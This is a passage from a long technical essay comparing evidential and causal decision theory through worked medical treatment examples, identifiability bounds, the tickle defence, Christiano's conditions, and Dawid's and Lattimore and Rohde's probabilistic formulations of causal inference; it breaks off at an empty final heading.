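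In the worked example, an act D and two other variables, A and B, each take the value 0 or 1. Utility is 1 if D matches A and 0 otherwise. D influences B, and the observer wants to know whether B influences A. When an intervention sets B to 0, the agent's best act is 0, so A is then more likely to be 0 than 1. The observer mixes this intervention, with weight q, with one that sets A to 1, and the agent switches from act 0 to act 1 as q falls below 5/7. If r is the probability that A is 0 when B is set to 0, act 0 succeeds with probability qr and act 1 with probability q(1 − r) + (1 − q). Setting these equal at q = 5/7 gives r = 0.7. Repeating the procedure with B set to 1 gives 0.1 for the corresponding probability, so B does influence A.

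However, the method assumes that the observer already knows which variables the act directly influences, and with what probabilities. In the front-door problem, the observer would already know how the practice affects the gut bacteria, and would only have to discover how the bacteria affect cancer. In the randomised trial, the drug influences death directly, so the observer would know the whole answer before seeing any choices. The clinic construction avoids this problem because it reveals the effect of the act itself.

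The method is also slow. It tries every combination of settings for the other variables, so in the worst case the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of variables. The ID algorithm is far faster, but it is given the graph, which this method has to discover.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers, proves the general result that agents who adapt to such changes must have learned the causal model, even when their acts affect the environment. It also gives conditions under which one adaptable agent's choices are enough to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

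In the reverse direction, *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) shows how an agent with a causal model can plan without being told what has changed in her environment. She assigns a probability to each combination of current state and possible change, and updates these probabilities as she observes more. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value of her best plan keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods rely on.

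### Preferences over interventions

All these results assume an agent who chooses correctly. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, instead ask what we can infer from an agent's preferences alone, whether or not her beliefs are true. Her options are interventions such as do(a), including conditional ones like "if the interest rate is 5%, borrow a million dollars; otherwise do nothing".

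Suppose a central banker cares about unemployment. In some fully described situation, she is indifferent between raising the interest rate and raising it while also fixing unemployment at 5%. This suggests that she expects the higher rate alone to lead to 5% unemployment. Halpern and Piermont use this kind of indifference to define what an agent takes to be the result of an intervention.

They then prove that her preferences satisfy five axioms if and only if she ranks interventions by expected utility in some causal model. One axiom is a general consistency condition. The others concern causes:

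- After any intervention, every other variable has at least one value that passes the indifference test.
- Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing.
- Once the factors outside the model are fixed, she treats at most one complete description of the situation as possible.
- Influence never runs in a circle.

More than one causal model can fit the banker's preferences, even if they satisfy the axioms. If she did not care about unemployment at all, she would be indifferent between fixing it at 5% and fixing it at 10%, and her preferences would fit models that disagree about how interest rates affect it. The causal model is unique, apart from situations she considers impossible, exactly when a single value of each variable passes the indifference test after each intervention. An outsider can therefore learn an agent's causal beliefs from her preferences only where those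 beliefs matter to her.

This result closely links preferences to causal models, but it does not establish Shpitser's step. A doctor who mistook a prior illness for a complication could satisfy every axiom while giving patients the wrong treatment. If he were unsure which it was, he would violate the last axiom, because he would think that influence might run in either direction between the treatment and the condition. The theorem also covers only decisions made in one step, which excludes a HAART plan whose second stage depends on vitals recorded after the first. Most importantly for the dispute over EDT, Halpern and Piermont define the options as interventions from the start, without arguing that every reasonable agent must think of her own acts this way.

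### One decision needs only the order of the acts

Ge, Cai and colleagues, in *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, divide the use of causal knowledge in decisions into three tasks: discovering the causal structure, learning the effects, and using both to find a policy. Someone making a single decision can sometimes skip most of the second task. In the prior-illness hospital, the true death rates are 36% with treatment and 52% without. A doctor who estimated them at 10% and 90% would be far off but would still treat. If the true rates were 30% and 31% and he estimated them at 31% and 30%, each estimate would be off by only one point, but he would choose the worse act. That mistake would lead to only one extra death per hundred patients.

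In the zidovudine study, the misleading mortality ratio of 0.4 and the preferred ratio of 0.7 both favour the drug. They would lead to different decisions only if the drug had some drawback. If its side effects were bad enough that it was worth taking only when it cut mortality by at least half, a ratio of 0.4 would justify taking it but a ratio of 0.7 would not.

Confounding can even make a correct ranking look clearer than it is. If doctors give a helpful drug mainly to patients who were already likely to survive, comparing raw death rates exaggerates the benefit but still favours the right act. Someone who relies on the raw rates for this reason needn't know the size of the effect, but he must know that the doctors favoured healthier patients, which is itself a causal claim about the records.

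How much information about effects a rule needs therefore depends on the range of decisions it has to get right. In the prior-illness hospital, treatment lowers the death rate by 16 percentage points. Suppose it also has side effects, and patients differ in how large a reduction would make these worth bearing. A patient who requires a reduction of at least 10 points should take the treatment, and one who requires at least 20 should refuse it. If doctors correctly advised patients with every possible threshold, their advice would reveal the 16-point figure, even though each piece of advice required only knowing whether the reduction met that patient's threshold.

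The inference from choosing well to computing the effects is therefore sound for a rule that must succeed on every graph with every set of options, as long as the effects are identifiable. It does not hold for a rule that only has to get one decision, or a limited range of decisions, right. A defender of EDT could accept this and claim only that EDT works well in ordinary life, but Shpitser's treatment problems are ordinary enough that she would still have to solve them.

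### When the data do not determine the effect

Data can still bound an effect that is not identifiable. Suppose the hospital with 1,000 patients has lost the column for C, and a hidden variable may have influenced both who got the treatment and who died. The doctor knows only that half the patients got the treatment, and that 60% of the treated and 20% of the untreated died.

If the hospital had treated everyone, the 300 treated patients who died would still have died. The records do not establish how many of the 500 untreated patients would have died with treatment, so the death rate under treatment could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. Similarly, if the hospital had treated no one, the 100 untreated patients who died would still have died, along with anywhere from none to all of the 500 treated patients. The death rate without treatment is therefore between 0.1 and 0.6.

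These ranges overlap, so the records do not show which act is better. Treating everyone instead of no one could save as many as 30 lives per hundred patients or cause as many as 70 more deaths. The earlier answers for the two hospital graphs both lie within these limits. For two acts and an outcome such as death, limits calculated this way always allow for benefit, harm or no effect.

But suppose that a clinic offers an alternative with a known death risk of 0.05. The doctor should send everyone there, because 0.05 is below the lowest possible risk with or without his own treatment. This is right whatever the causal graph, and he doesn't need to know any effect of his treatment to choose it. He would be equally sure not to use the clinic if its risk were 0.9, and the choice is difficult only when the risk is intermediate.

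Extra structure can settle the choice between the original two acts while leaving their effects unidentified. Suppose researchers draw lots to decide which of 2,000 patients receive a letter inviting them to take a drug, and the letter can affect survival only by changing who takes the drug. Statisticians call such a letter an instrument. Of the 1,000 patients with a letter, 900 take the drug and 180 of these die. Of the 1,000 without a letter, 900 do not take the drug and 450 of these die. The remaining 100 patients with a letter do not take the drug, and the remaining 100 without a letter do.

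Because the researchers drew lots, each group represents the whole population. If everyone took the drug, the death rate would be between 18% and 28%, depending on how many of the 100 who declined it would die. If no one took it, the rate would be between 45% and 55%. The drug therefore saves between 17 and 37 lives per hundred patients, so the doctor should recommend it. Yet the ID algorithm reports failure, because a hidden cause may influence both taking the drug and dying.

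A rule that picks the right act whenever the graph and data determine one must therefore succeed on some problems that the ID algorithm does not solve. It could do so by choosing any causal model that fits the known graph and the records, inventing hidden variables where necessary, and recommending the act that is best in that model. If the same act is best in every such model, it is best in the chosen one. In the letter example, the rule might choose a model with a death rate of 20% under the drug or one with a rate of 27%, but it would recommend the drug either way.

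Such a rule would never have to check whether an effect is identifiable. When an effect is identifiable, all the models agree on it, so the rule would still calculate it correctly. This weakens the connection between Shpitser's argument and the ID algorithm in particular, since another procedure could calculate the same effects. It helps a defender of EDT less, because the rule also uses arrows and interventions.

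If models that fit the graph and the data favour different acts, "the right act" is ambiguous. It could mean the act that would in fact turn out best, but no rule could reliably find that act from the records. It could also mean the best act given the doctor's own probabilities for the models. He chose this way earlier, when he did not know whether C was a prior illness or a complication.

A doctor who has no such probabilities could use the limits directly. The worst possible death rate is 0.6 without treatment and 0.8 with it, so a doctor who wanted to avoid the worst outcome would withhold treatment. He could instead limit his regret. Treating everyone could lead to up to 70 more deaths per hundred patients than treating no one, and treating no one could lead to up to 30 more than treating everyone. If he drew lots and treated 30% of his patients, the expected number of extra deaths compared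 with the better act could not exceed 21 per hundred, because 0.3 × 70 and 0.7 × 30 are both 21. Drawing lots would also give him a randomised trial, whose results would eventually show which act was better.

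## The evidential reply that one's own choice is not a past record

In the hospital example, 60% of the treated patients died, and naive EDT takes this as the probability that a new patient will die if her doctor treats her. Defenders of EDT reject that step. One of them, in the comments on *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, pointed out that "I do X" and "some agent in a data set did X" are obviously different events, and that EDT conditions on the first. The doctor should therefore use

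P(this patient dies | I treat her, data),

where the data include the records and anything else he knows. The death rate among the treated is the probability that a patient picked at random from the records died, given that somebody treated her.

### The old doctors' reasons and the new doctor's

These two probabilities differ when the people in the records had reasons for acting that the agent lacks. In the hospital where C is a prior illness, the doctors mostly treated the ill, so 90% of treated patients were ill and their death rate was high.

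The new patient's doctor does not know whether she is ill, so he cannot be treating her because she is. His decision therefore gives him no evidence about her condition, and his probability that she is ill stays at one half whichever option he considers. P(dies | I treat, data) is then 0.36 and P(dies | I withhold, data) is 0.52, so he should treat her. CDT gets the same figures from the g-formula, but here they are probabilities conditional on the doctor's own act.

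A reference class is the group of cases whose frequencies someone uses to judge a new case. Naive EDT uses the class of all treated patients. A better class would be patients treated by doctors who knew nothing about them, but the records contain none. Classes closer to the agent's own situation usually have fewer records, so the doctor has to calculate his probability from the records of patients in a different position. When another participant suggested collecting more information, Shpitser answered that medical researchers have to draw conclusions from the dataset they have.

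Shpitser also asked where any textbook defines EDT in terms of "I do X". If this event obeys the standard axioms for do(x), he said, EDT is CDT in a different syntax, and if it does not, EDT will give wrong answers. Two axioms he named are effectiveness, which requires that X has the value x after do(x), and consistency, which requires that setting X to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. His opponent replied that EDT and CDT still differ whenever an agent's choice is correlated with something in the past that it does not cause, as in Newcomb's problem.

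Pallas gave a medical example of such a difference. Suppose a reliable forecaster shows that healthy patients with misleading symptoms go to doctors who reason evidentially, and sick patients to doctors who reason causally. Pallas would then withhold the drug, because withholding it on evidential grounds would be a sign that the patient is healthy. But a doctor who already knows that he reasons evidentially has this sign before he decides, and still has it if he prescribes the drug.

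### If everyone reasoned evidentially

One can also describe naive EDT as selection bias, which is treating a sample as representative when the way it was selected makes it unrepresentative. An agent who imagines herself smoking and then assigns herself the cancer rate of smokers treats herself as a random draw from the smokers, even though most of them smoked for reasons other than hers.

Suppose everyone in the smoking lesion story followed naive EDT and nobody knew whether they had the lesion. Then nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation between smoking and cancer. The correlation must come from people who decide in some other way or who know whether they have the lesion, so it is poor evidence of what smoking would indicate about a naive EDT agent. If the agents compared themselves only with each other, they would have no evidence that smoking was a bad sign, and they could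 start smoking.

A commenter on *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* applied this to the ice cream problem, in which people who drank the winning soda tend to choose chocolate. If experimenters hand out the sodas fairly and everyone who uses a certain decision rule chooses chocolate, half of these people drank the winning soda. Among them, choosing chocolate is no evidence of having won, so each might as well take vanilla and the thousand dollars. Pallas replied that the soda might influence which decision theory people find convincing, in which case the correlation would hold even among people who reason carefully. Another reader answered that this would not affect anyone who committed to a theory before drinking the soda and stuck to it.

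Pallas does accept that the reference class matters. In one of the essay's thought experiments, carriers of one gene live to 100 and carriers of another die at about 40, and a perfect predictor announces that the first group will press button A and the second button B. Pallas would press A. Suppose instead that 90% of the long-lived carriers press A without thinking, while 10% of the short-lived carriers press it because of evidential reasoning. In the general population, pressing A is then evidence of a long life, but anyone who presses it because of evidential reasoning must be a short-lived carrier.

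The essay proposes judging whether a study predicts anything about its reader by asking how accurately it describes its subjects and how well they represent people who know its results when they act. The hospital records describe their subjects accurately, but those subjects poorly represent someone who has read the records, because the earlier doctors were responding to an illness that the new doctor cannot see.

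### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed a more precise version of this reply in the 1980s. It has become known as the tickle defence, after the urge, or "tickle", that an agent notices before she acts. Applied to the smoking lesion, it has four steps:

1. The lesion can lead someone to choose smoking only by affecting her reasons, for example by giving her a craving.
2. She knows her reasons before she chooses.
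3. Among people with the same reasons, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who abstain.
4. Once she has taken her craving into account, her choice therefore tells her nothing more about the lesion.

In statistical terms, the craving screens off the act from the lesion. We can add the craving to the earlier table, multiplying the population by nine to keep the figures whole numbers. Suppose everyone with the lesion has the craving, and so does one in nine of the others. Of the people with the craving, 90% smoke, and nobody without it does.

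| | People | With the lesion | Cancers | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, smokes | 2,340 | 1,620 | 1,530 | 65% |
| Craving, does not smoke | 260 | 180 | 170 | 65% |
| No craving, does not smoke | 6,400 | 0 | 640 | 10% |

Over the whole population, smokers still have a cancer rate of 65% and non-smokers 12%. But an agent who has noticed her craving should look only at the first two rows, where the rates are equal. With the earlier utilities, EDT gives smoking a score of −5.5 and abstaining −6.5, so it recommends smoking. Noticing the craving raises her probability of cancer from 26% to 65%, but abstaining would not lower it.

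The defence also helps with David Lewis's charge that EDT recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think that Lewis was right about EDT, but that Newcomb's problem, the case he relied on, does not prove it. Pallas discusses a simpler case, in which a woman awaiting the results of a lung biopsy considers giving the clinic a false address. Suppose the clinic writes only to patients who have cancer. Hearing nothing would normally be good news, but if she gives a false address, no letter will reach her whether she has cancer or not. Because she knows this, the absence of a letter is no evidence about whether she has cancer, and EDT gives her no reason to lie about her address.

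Critics can attack the first two steps. The first may fail because the lesion may affect how people deliberate rather than what they want. A common response is that people whose lesion determines their choice are not following EDT, so it is pointless to ask what EDT would advise. This works if the lesion fully determines the choice, but less well if it only influences a decision the agent otherwise makes herself. The second step requires more self-knowledge than most people have. A later version, the metatickle defence, lets the agent, as she deliberates, also take account of what she expects to choose, but it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which many defenders of EDT would not accept.

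The doctor needs much less self-knowledge than the smoker. In the second treatment problem, the patient's vitals could influence the doctor's choice only through something he had seen or heard about her, and by assumption he has seen and heard nothing.

### Price on acting freely

Price has long argued that an agent should not treat her own choices as symptoms. In earlier work with Peter Menzies, he argued that the probabilities that matter to her are the ones she assigns to outcomes supposing that she brings about the act freely, as if it had no earlier history. If she thinks of smoking in this way, it cannot be a sign of the lesion, because it could be one only if the lesion were part of its history. The only correlations left are between the act and what follows from it.

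Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, connects EDT and CDT by an analogy with chance. Lewis held that part of what makes something a chance is that knowing it constrains how confident a rational person should be. Someone who knows that a coin is fair, and has no special information about the toss, should be 50% confident of heads. Price proposes that beliefs about causes likewise constrain the conditional probabilities EDT uses, and that this is part of what causation is. A doctor who is sure that treatment cannot cause a patient's prior illness would then be irrational to regard treating the patient as evidence of that illness. On this view CDT and EDT describe the same thing, CDT from the objective side and EDT from the subjective side.

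Price expects experts to suspect a verbal trick, since renaming the theories cannot make an irrational act rational. In the treatment problems, though, his proposal challenges Shpitser's accusation that a successful user of EDT would be reinventing CDT. If causal beliefs are partly beliefs about what one's own acts are evidence for, someone can reach CDT's figures through EDT without borrowing them from a rival theory. But the proposal takes the doctor's causal beliefs as given. It specifies how they should constrain his probabilities once he knows that the illness came first, and it does not help him estimate an effect from a complicated set of records.

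### Christiano's two conditions

Paul Christiano stated exactly when the two theories agree. His argument uses a causal graph that includes the agent's own decision, and it has two conditions:

- The agent's beliefs satisfy every conditional independence that the graph implies.
- She evaluates each act conditional on choosing it after receiving the inputs she actually received.

Write D for the decision, Z for all its inputs (its parents in the graph) and Y for the outcome. By the first condition, her beliefs factorise along the graph. One factor, P(d | z), describes how the inputs lead to the decision. Multiply all the other factors together, sum over every variable except D, Z and Y, and call the result R(y, z, d). Then

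P(y | d, z) = P(d | z) · R(y, z, d) / (P(d | z) · P(z)) = R(y, z, d) / P(z).

To find the effect of an intervention on D, the g-formula deletes P(d | z), which leaves P(y, z | do(d)) = R(y, z, d). The inputs come before the decision, so setting the decision does not change their probability, and

P(y | do(d), z) = R(y, z, d) / P(z).

Conditioning on all the inputs gives the same result as intervening, because conditioning makes the factor for the decision cancel and intervening deletes that factor from the start.

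Because P(d | z) cancels, the agent also never has to calculate how likely she is to choose each act. That calculation would be impossible, because it would require a graph of everything leading to her decision, including her whole process of reasoning, and that graph would be far too large to write down.

In the second treatment problem, the doctor's inputs include his training, the records and what he ate for breakfast, but not the new patient's vitals. Given what he already knows, none of these inputs is correlated with her vitals, so neither is his choice. Christiano allows that the theories can disagree in other cases. If another agent reasons identically to the one deciding, or someone can predict the decision accurately, the deciding agent's choice may be correlated with things it does not physically cause. That agent's beliefs then violate the first condition for the physical causal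 graph.

### Inputs the agent does not know

The proof requires the agent to condition on the actual value of every input, but she may be unaware of some inputs. Suppose the lesion also weakens people's resolve in a way they cannot feel. Of the 2,600 people with the craving, 95% of the 1,800 with the lesion now smoke, compared with half of the 800 without it. The cancer rate among people with the craving is then 75% for smokers and 25% for abstainers. An agent who knew these figures and saw herself as typical of this group would abstain under EDT, although abstaining would not lower her risk.

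Inputs the agent does not know about are less of a problem for CDT, because do(d) cuts the arrows from all her inputs. A defender of EDT can reply that the agent should condition on the output of her own decision procedure, and that a fact the procedure never uses is not one of its inputs. This reply works for a lesion that has no effect on the procedure, but not for one that affects it without her noticing. Similarly, if a doctor unconsciously noticed that a patient looked ill, and this made him more inclined to treat her, his decision would be evidence of her illness. Shpitser's problems exclude this by stipulating that the doctor learns nothing about the patient.

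### Acts the agent is certain not to perform

EDT cannot evaluate an act whose probability is zero, because conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. Yet an agent has to evaluate an act in order to reject it. So once the naive EDT agents described above are certain that none of them will smoke, they can no longer work out what smoking would indicate.

The usual remedy is to suppose that the agent has a small chance of doing each act by accident, and to let this chance shrink towards zero. In Christiano's formula, P(d | z) cancels however small it is, so the limit equals the effect of the intervention. But this assumes that the accidents are unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. Suppose that a doctor always treats unless an emergency distracts him, and that patients are more likely to die during emergencies. However rare emergencies are, the death rate among untreated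 patients will include their effect. The accidents have to resemble the coin flips of a randomised trial. A defender of EDT can state this requirement as an independence between variables, without mentioning causes, but this is exactly the independence that an intervention creates.

### Markets that condition on somebody else's choice

In a conditional prediction market, people trade bets on what will happen if a government adopts a policy, and get their money back if it does not. Some people propose using the prices to decide which policies to support. But a government may have reasons for its choice that the traders cannot see.

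Suppose officials know whether the economic outlook is good or bad, each of which is equally likely, and traders do not. A stimulus reduces the risk of recession from 80% to 60% if the outlook is bad, and from 20% to 10% if it is good. The government adopts the stimulus 90% of the time when the outlook is bad and 10% of the time when it is good. Well-informed traders would then put the risk of recession at

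0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55 with the stimulus, and

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 without it.

A voter who relied on these prices would oppose the stimulus, even though adopting it regardless of the outlook would reduce the risk from 50% to 35%.

EDT does not require her to use the prices, because they condition on the government's choice and she is deciding whether to support the policy, which is again the distinction between the agent and the records. But her support matters mainly through its effect on the government, so she still needs to know what would happen if the government adopted the stimulus because of public pressure and not because of a bad outlook. The prices would be a good guide if officials published their forecast before trading began, since the traders would then know the relevant input. If the outlook were bad, the prices would show risks of 60% and 80%. Without the forecast,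 she has to correct for the confounding herself, as in the second treatment problem.

### Whether knowing one's inputs is causal knowledge

Calling a variable an input to a decision seems to mean that it influences the decision, which is a causal claim. Defenders of EDT reply that every decision rule needs inputs, so an agent must already have access to them to decide at all. The doctor, for example, can list what he has read about a patient without drawing a causal graph.

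But the doctor also relies on a negative claim, that nothing outside this list connects his choice with her condition. A defender can also express this claim as an independence between his choice and her condition, given what he knows. A joint distribution that includes his decision can therefore contain information that the records lack. Christiano gave this answer to Shpitser's two chains, which could not be distinguished from the data until Christiano added the agent's decision to each.

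The evidential reply handles the effects of the agent's own decision better than causal relationships among other things. A researcher deciding which study to fund might want to know whether a blood marker causes a disease, even though none of her options changes the marker. She can learn little about this from her beliefs about her own decision, yet the answer may determine which study is worth funding. The treatment problems raise a similar difficulty, because the doctor has to interpret choices that other people made.

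### What is left of the four problems

For the second problem, the reply succeeds. The doctor's choice is not evidence about the new patient's vitals, so he weights each group's death rate by its share of the population and gets Shpitser's answer. He still has to assume that patients with the same vitals respond to the drug as those in the records did (see the next section). He also has to know that the vitals came before the treatment. If C is instead a complication, his decision to treat is evidence that the patient will develop it, and the correct probability of death under treatment goes back up to 60%.

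The third problem requires the evidentialist to keep one correlation from the records and discard another. The doctors in the records gave the second stage mostly to patients with poor vitals. A doctor who commits in advance to treating at both stages does not choose the second stage because of poor vitals, so the evidentialist should discard this correlation. But he should keep the one between the first stage and vitals, because discarding it too would return him to using the same weights for every plan, which wrongly favours skipping the first stage.

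He can justify treating the two stages differently, because the first was decided by drawing lots and the second by doctors who had seen the vitals. That justification uses information about how the records came about, and he needs more such information to see why the hidden frailty doesn't make the calculation wrong. Shpitser credited Christiano with trying to solve this problem without causal language, and said that he had run out of time.

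In the fourth problem, the doctor learns from the reply only that the raw rates are wrong. His recommendation is not evidence about the patient's hidden trait, so he should not expect a cancer risk of 59% with the practice and 31% without it. From the recorded practice and cancers alone, he can conclude only that the risk would be between 29.5% and 79.5% if everyone followed the practice and between 15.5% and 65.5% if nobody did. To reach 39% and 51%, he has to use the data on gut bacteria and combine the two links of the chain, and neither the tickle defence nor Christiano's two conditions include a method for doing this.

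## Causal inference written as conditional probability

Statisticians can calculate causal effects, including the one in the fourth treatment problem, with ordinary conditional probabilities. Their methods all require an assumption about how the old records relate to the new patient, and much of the dispute over EDT is about whether an evidentialist may use that assumption.

### A variable for how the treatment came about

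Philip Dawid, a statistician, thinks "assisted decision making" would be a better name for most of causal inference, because its purpose is to help someone choose by using data about other people. His *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) adds a regime indicator to each problem, a variable that shows whether people chose an act in the usual way or an intervention set it. For a treatment A, the indicator F has three values. F = treat and F = withhold mean that someone imposes that option, and F = idle means that doctors choose as they normally would. The hospital's records come from the idle regime, but the new patient's doctor has to choose between the other two. Dawid can write the effect of treating as P(y | F = treat), without the do operator.

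In the hospital where C is a prior illness, the rules of probability give

P(y | F = treat) = Σ P(c | F = treat) · P(y | c, A = 1, F = treat).

Nothing on the right comes from the records yet. To use them, the doctor has to assume that two quantities are the same in both regimes:

- P(c | F = treat) = P(c | F = idle). The illness is equally common whether or not anyone imposes a treatment.
- P(y | c, A = 1, F = treat) = P(y | c, A = 1, F = idle). Among treated patients with the same illness status, the death rate does not depend on whether doctors chose the treatment or someone imposed it.

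He can then read both factors off the table and get 0.36, as before. If C is a complication, the first equation is false, because imposing the treatment makes the complication more common. P(c | A = 1) stays the same instead, which gives 0.60. In this notation, the two hospitals differ only in which probabilities stay the same from one regime to another.

Dawid breaks the equation for the death rate into two conditions. Let A* be the treatment that the old doctors would have picked for a patient, whatever she actually receives. The first condition, *distributional consistency*, is that patients whose doctors would pick a given treatment fare the same whether the doctors give it or someone imposes it. The second and stronger condition, *ignorability*, is that the outcome under an imposed treatment is independent of A*. In this hospital, ignorability has to hold only among patients with the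 same illness status.

Ignorability cannot be tested from the records, because they contain no patient whose doctors chose the treatment but who did not receive it. According to Dawid, the most convincing reason to assume ignorability is that a randomising device assigned the treatments. In Shpitser's second problem, the reason is that the doctors based their choices only on the file.

F also differs from an ordinary variable in that Dawid gives it no probability, so P(y | F = treat) is one of a family of distributions, not a ratio of two probabilities. An evidentialist who is unsure what she will do could give F a probability, which would cancel as it did in Christiano's argument. Dawid treats the indicators as independent random variables in some proofs about problems with several acts. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) shows that this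 step does not fit his formalism, but that his conclusions are still correct.

### Putting the old records and the new patient in one model

Finnian Lattimore and David Rohde reach the same answers without a regime indicator. Lattimore and Rohde (2019), in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, build a single probability model in four steps:

1. Draw the causal graph once for every patient in the records.
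2. Give each variable its own unknown parameters, such as the share of patients who are ill or the death rate among treated patients who are ill.
3. Draw the graph again for the new patient, with the act set to the option under consideration and the arrows into it removed.
4. Use the same parameters in both drawings for every variable except the act.

The doctor starts with a prior distribution over the parameters and updates it on the records with Bayes' rule. Writing θ for all the parameters and a* and y* for the new patient's treatment and outcome, he gets

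P(y* | a*, records) = ∫ P(θ | records) · P(y* | a*, θ) dθ.

This averages the new patient's risk over all possible values of the parameters, weighted by their probability given the records. If he starts with uniform priors, he predicts a death rate of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after seeing k deaths among n patients. For treated patients with the condition, 297 deaths among 450 give a rate of 298/452, and the other rows are calculated the same way. When C is a prior illness, his patient's risk is 0.37 with treatment and 0.51 without, compared with 0.36 and 0.52 from the g-formula. The small differences come from the prior and shrink as the records grow. When C is a complication, the method gives 0.60 with treatment and 0.20 without.

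Lattimore and Rohde's own example, with 850 patients, has the same structure, and the better treatment again depends on the graph.

The front-door problem is harder because each person in the records has a hidden trait. No amount of data would reveal how common the trait is or how much it matters. The records in the earlier example would be the same if everyone with the trait followed the practice and nobody else did, with cancer rates of 55% and 75% (with and without the bacteria) among people with the trait and 15% and 35% among the others. The doctor will never know whether these figures or the earlier ones are true. He does not need to, because imposing the practice leads to a cancer risk of

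0.8 × (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.15) + 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.35) = 0.39

with these figures too, and forbidding it leads to 0.51, as before. Since the effect is identifiable, any parameters that fit both the graph and the records must agree on these two risks. So his answer settles down as the records grow, even though his beliefs about the trait do not.

The same reasoning applies to every identifiable effect, provided that the prior does not rule out the true parameters. Applying Bayes' rule to such a model is therefore a general way to work out these effects without the ID algorithm. Doing the calculation directly is difficult because it sums over a hidden trait for each person in the records. Lattimore and Rohde avoid this sum by rewriting the model so that the trait drops out, which leads to the front-door formula. They say they have no systematic way to find such rewritings, and suggest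 adapting the ID algorithm to do it.

### When the effect is not identifiable

The ID algorithm reports failure for an unidentifiable effect, but the Bayesian method still produces a number. In the hospital data with the column for C missing, 300 of the 500 treated patients died. The risk of death if everyone were treated is 0.3 + 0.5r, where r is the share of the 500 untreated patients who would have died with treatment. The risk if no one were treated is 0.1 + 0.5s, where s is the share of the 500 treated patients who would have died without it.

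The records contain no information about r or s. A doctor whose prior makes every value equally likely expects 0.5 for each, so he puts the risks at 0.55 and 0.35 and withholds treatment. Another doctor may think that his colleagues mostly treated the very ill. If he expects r to be 0.12 and s to be 0.84, he puts the risks at 0.36 and 0.52 and treats. More records of the same kind need not bring the two doctors' estimates closer together, however many there are.

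Lattimore and Rohde accept this and warn that someone in this position has to choose the prior very carefully. In a shorter paper, *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (2019), they add that the method may still give useful bounds. For someone who must act, a judgement that depends on the prior is better than no answer. But the formula looks the same whether the records or the prior determined the result, so the doctor also needs to check whether a different prior would change his decision.

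### Whether the method avoids causal assumptions

Step 3 of the method removes the arrows into the act, as an intervention does, so Shpitser could say that the method still relies on causal reasoning. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) answer in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* that the same assumptions can be written without causal notation. Their example is a survey in which people with worse headaches take more aspirin, so higher doses go with longer headaches even though aspirin shortens them. They write one joint distribution that covers both the survey and a person who receives an assigned dose. In this "twin model", the arrows express only which variables are independent, and one can reverse an arrow if the independences stay the same. The causal content is the assumption that headaches respond to aspirin in the same way in both settings and that the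 assigned dose is unrelated to how bad the headache was.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues regard the argument over whether statistics can handle causes as mainly semantic. Pearl and others say it cannot, using "statistical" to mean methods that deal only with associations among the recorded variables. They are right in that narrow sense, as the two-hospital example proves. But probability theory also covers joint distributions over situations nobody has observed yet, such as the new patient's treatment.

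In 2022 Shpitser, Dawid and Pearl debated where the assumptions come from. Shpitser (2022), in *Comment on: "Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality"*, pointed out that many studies aim to establish a scientific relationship rather than to help with a particular decision. He also saw no reason for Dawid's framework to use causal graphs, since nothing in it requires one apart from the link between F, A* and A. But he approved of its restriction to interventions on a few chosen variables, which he thought closer to how subject experts think about causes. A common standard is to include only variables for which one can at least imagine a randomised trial.

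Shpitser then solved the front-door problem in Dawid's notation. The usual proofs use a hypothetical intervention on the mediator, which in the earlier example would mean setting whether someone has the gut bacteria. His proof needs only the regime indicator for the practice. It adjusts for A*, what a person would have done of her own accord, as if it were a recorded confounder. He also derived the formula for a harder graph, which is a ratio of two sums, by treating the fixing step of the ID algorithm as a purely probabilistic operation. He thought it was not obvious how to find such derivations in general.

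Dawid (2022), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality: Response to Shpitser*, replied that his approach does not rest on graphs. It starts from judgements that certain distributions are the same in every regime, and everything else follows by algebra. His own proof of the front-door formula uses three such judgements, which in the earlier example are:

- The hidden trait is equally common in every regime.
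- Among people who are alike in the practice, the bacteria depend on neither the trait nor the regime.
- Among people who are alike in the trait and the bacteria, cancer depends on neither the practice nor the regime.

From these he derives

P(y | F = a) = Σ P(w | a) · Σ P(u) · P(y | w, u),

where every probability on the right belongs to the idle regime. Replacing the inner sum by one over a′ gives the front-door formula. This is the calculation that the evidential reply lacked in the fourth treatment problem, and every step of it is about conditional probabilities.

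In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) agreed that a suitable regime indicator gives Dawid all the capabilities of the do-calculus, but denied that Dawid could do without causal arrows. Suppose U influences both X and Y, and X influences Y. Then U is independent of the regime indicator for X. If we reverse all three arrows, the graph fits exactly the same records, but now Y is independent of the indicator and U is not. Anyone choosing which independence to write down must therefore already know which way the arrows point.

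Pearl also thinks people store causal knowledge by remembering which variables "listen to" which others, rather than as lists of independences, even for causes nobody could manipulate, such as the moon's effect on the tides. After 37 years of using Dawid's notation, he still could not look at a list of independences and be sure that no symbol was missing, but he could tell at once whether a graph matched what he knew.

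Pearl's example shows that the independences must come from somewhere other than the records, and Dawid agrees. Pearl's point about memory explains why doctors might prefer to work with graphs, but it does not show that a decision rule must contain them. A doctor could learn from a small trial that imposing the treatment leaves the share of patients with condition C unchanged, and write this down as an independence without drawing a graph. In large problems, though, the independences are hard to list correctly without a graph, so an evidentialist would probably draw one.

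### Whether the result is still EDT

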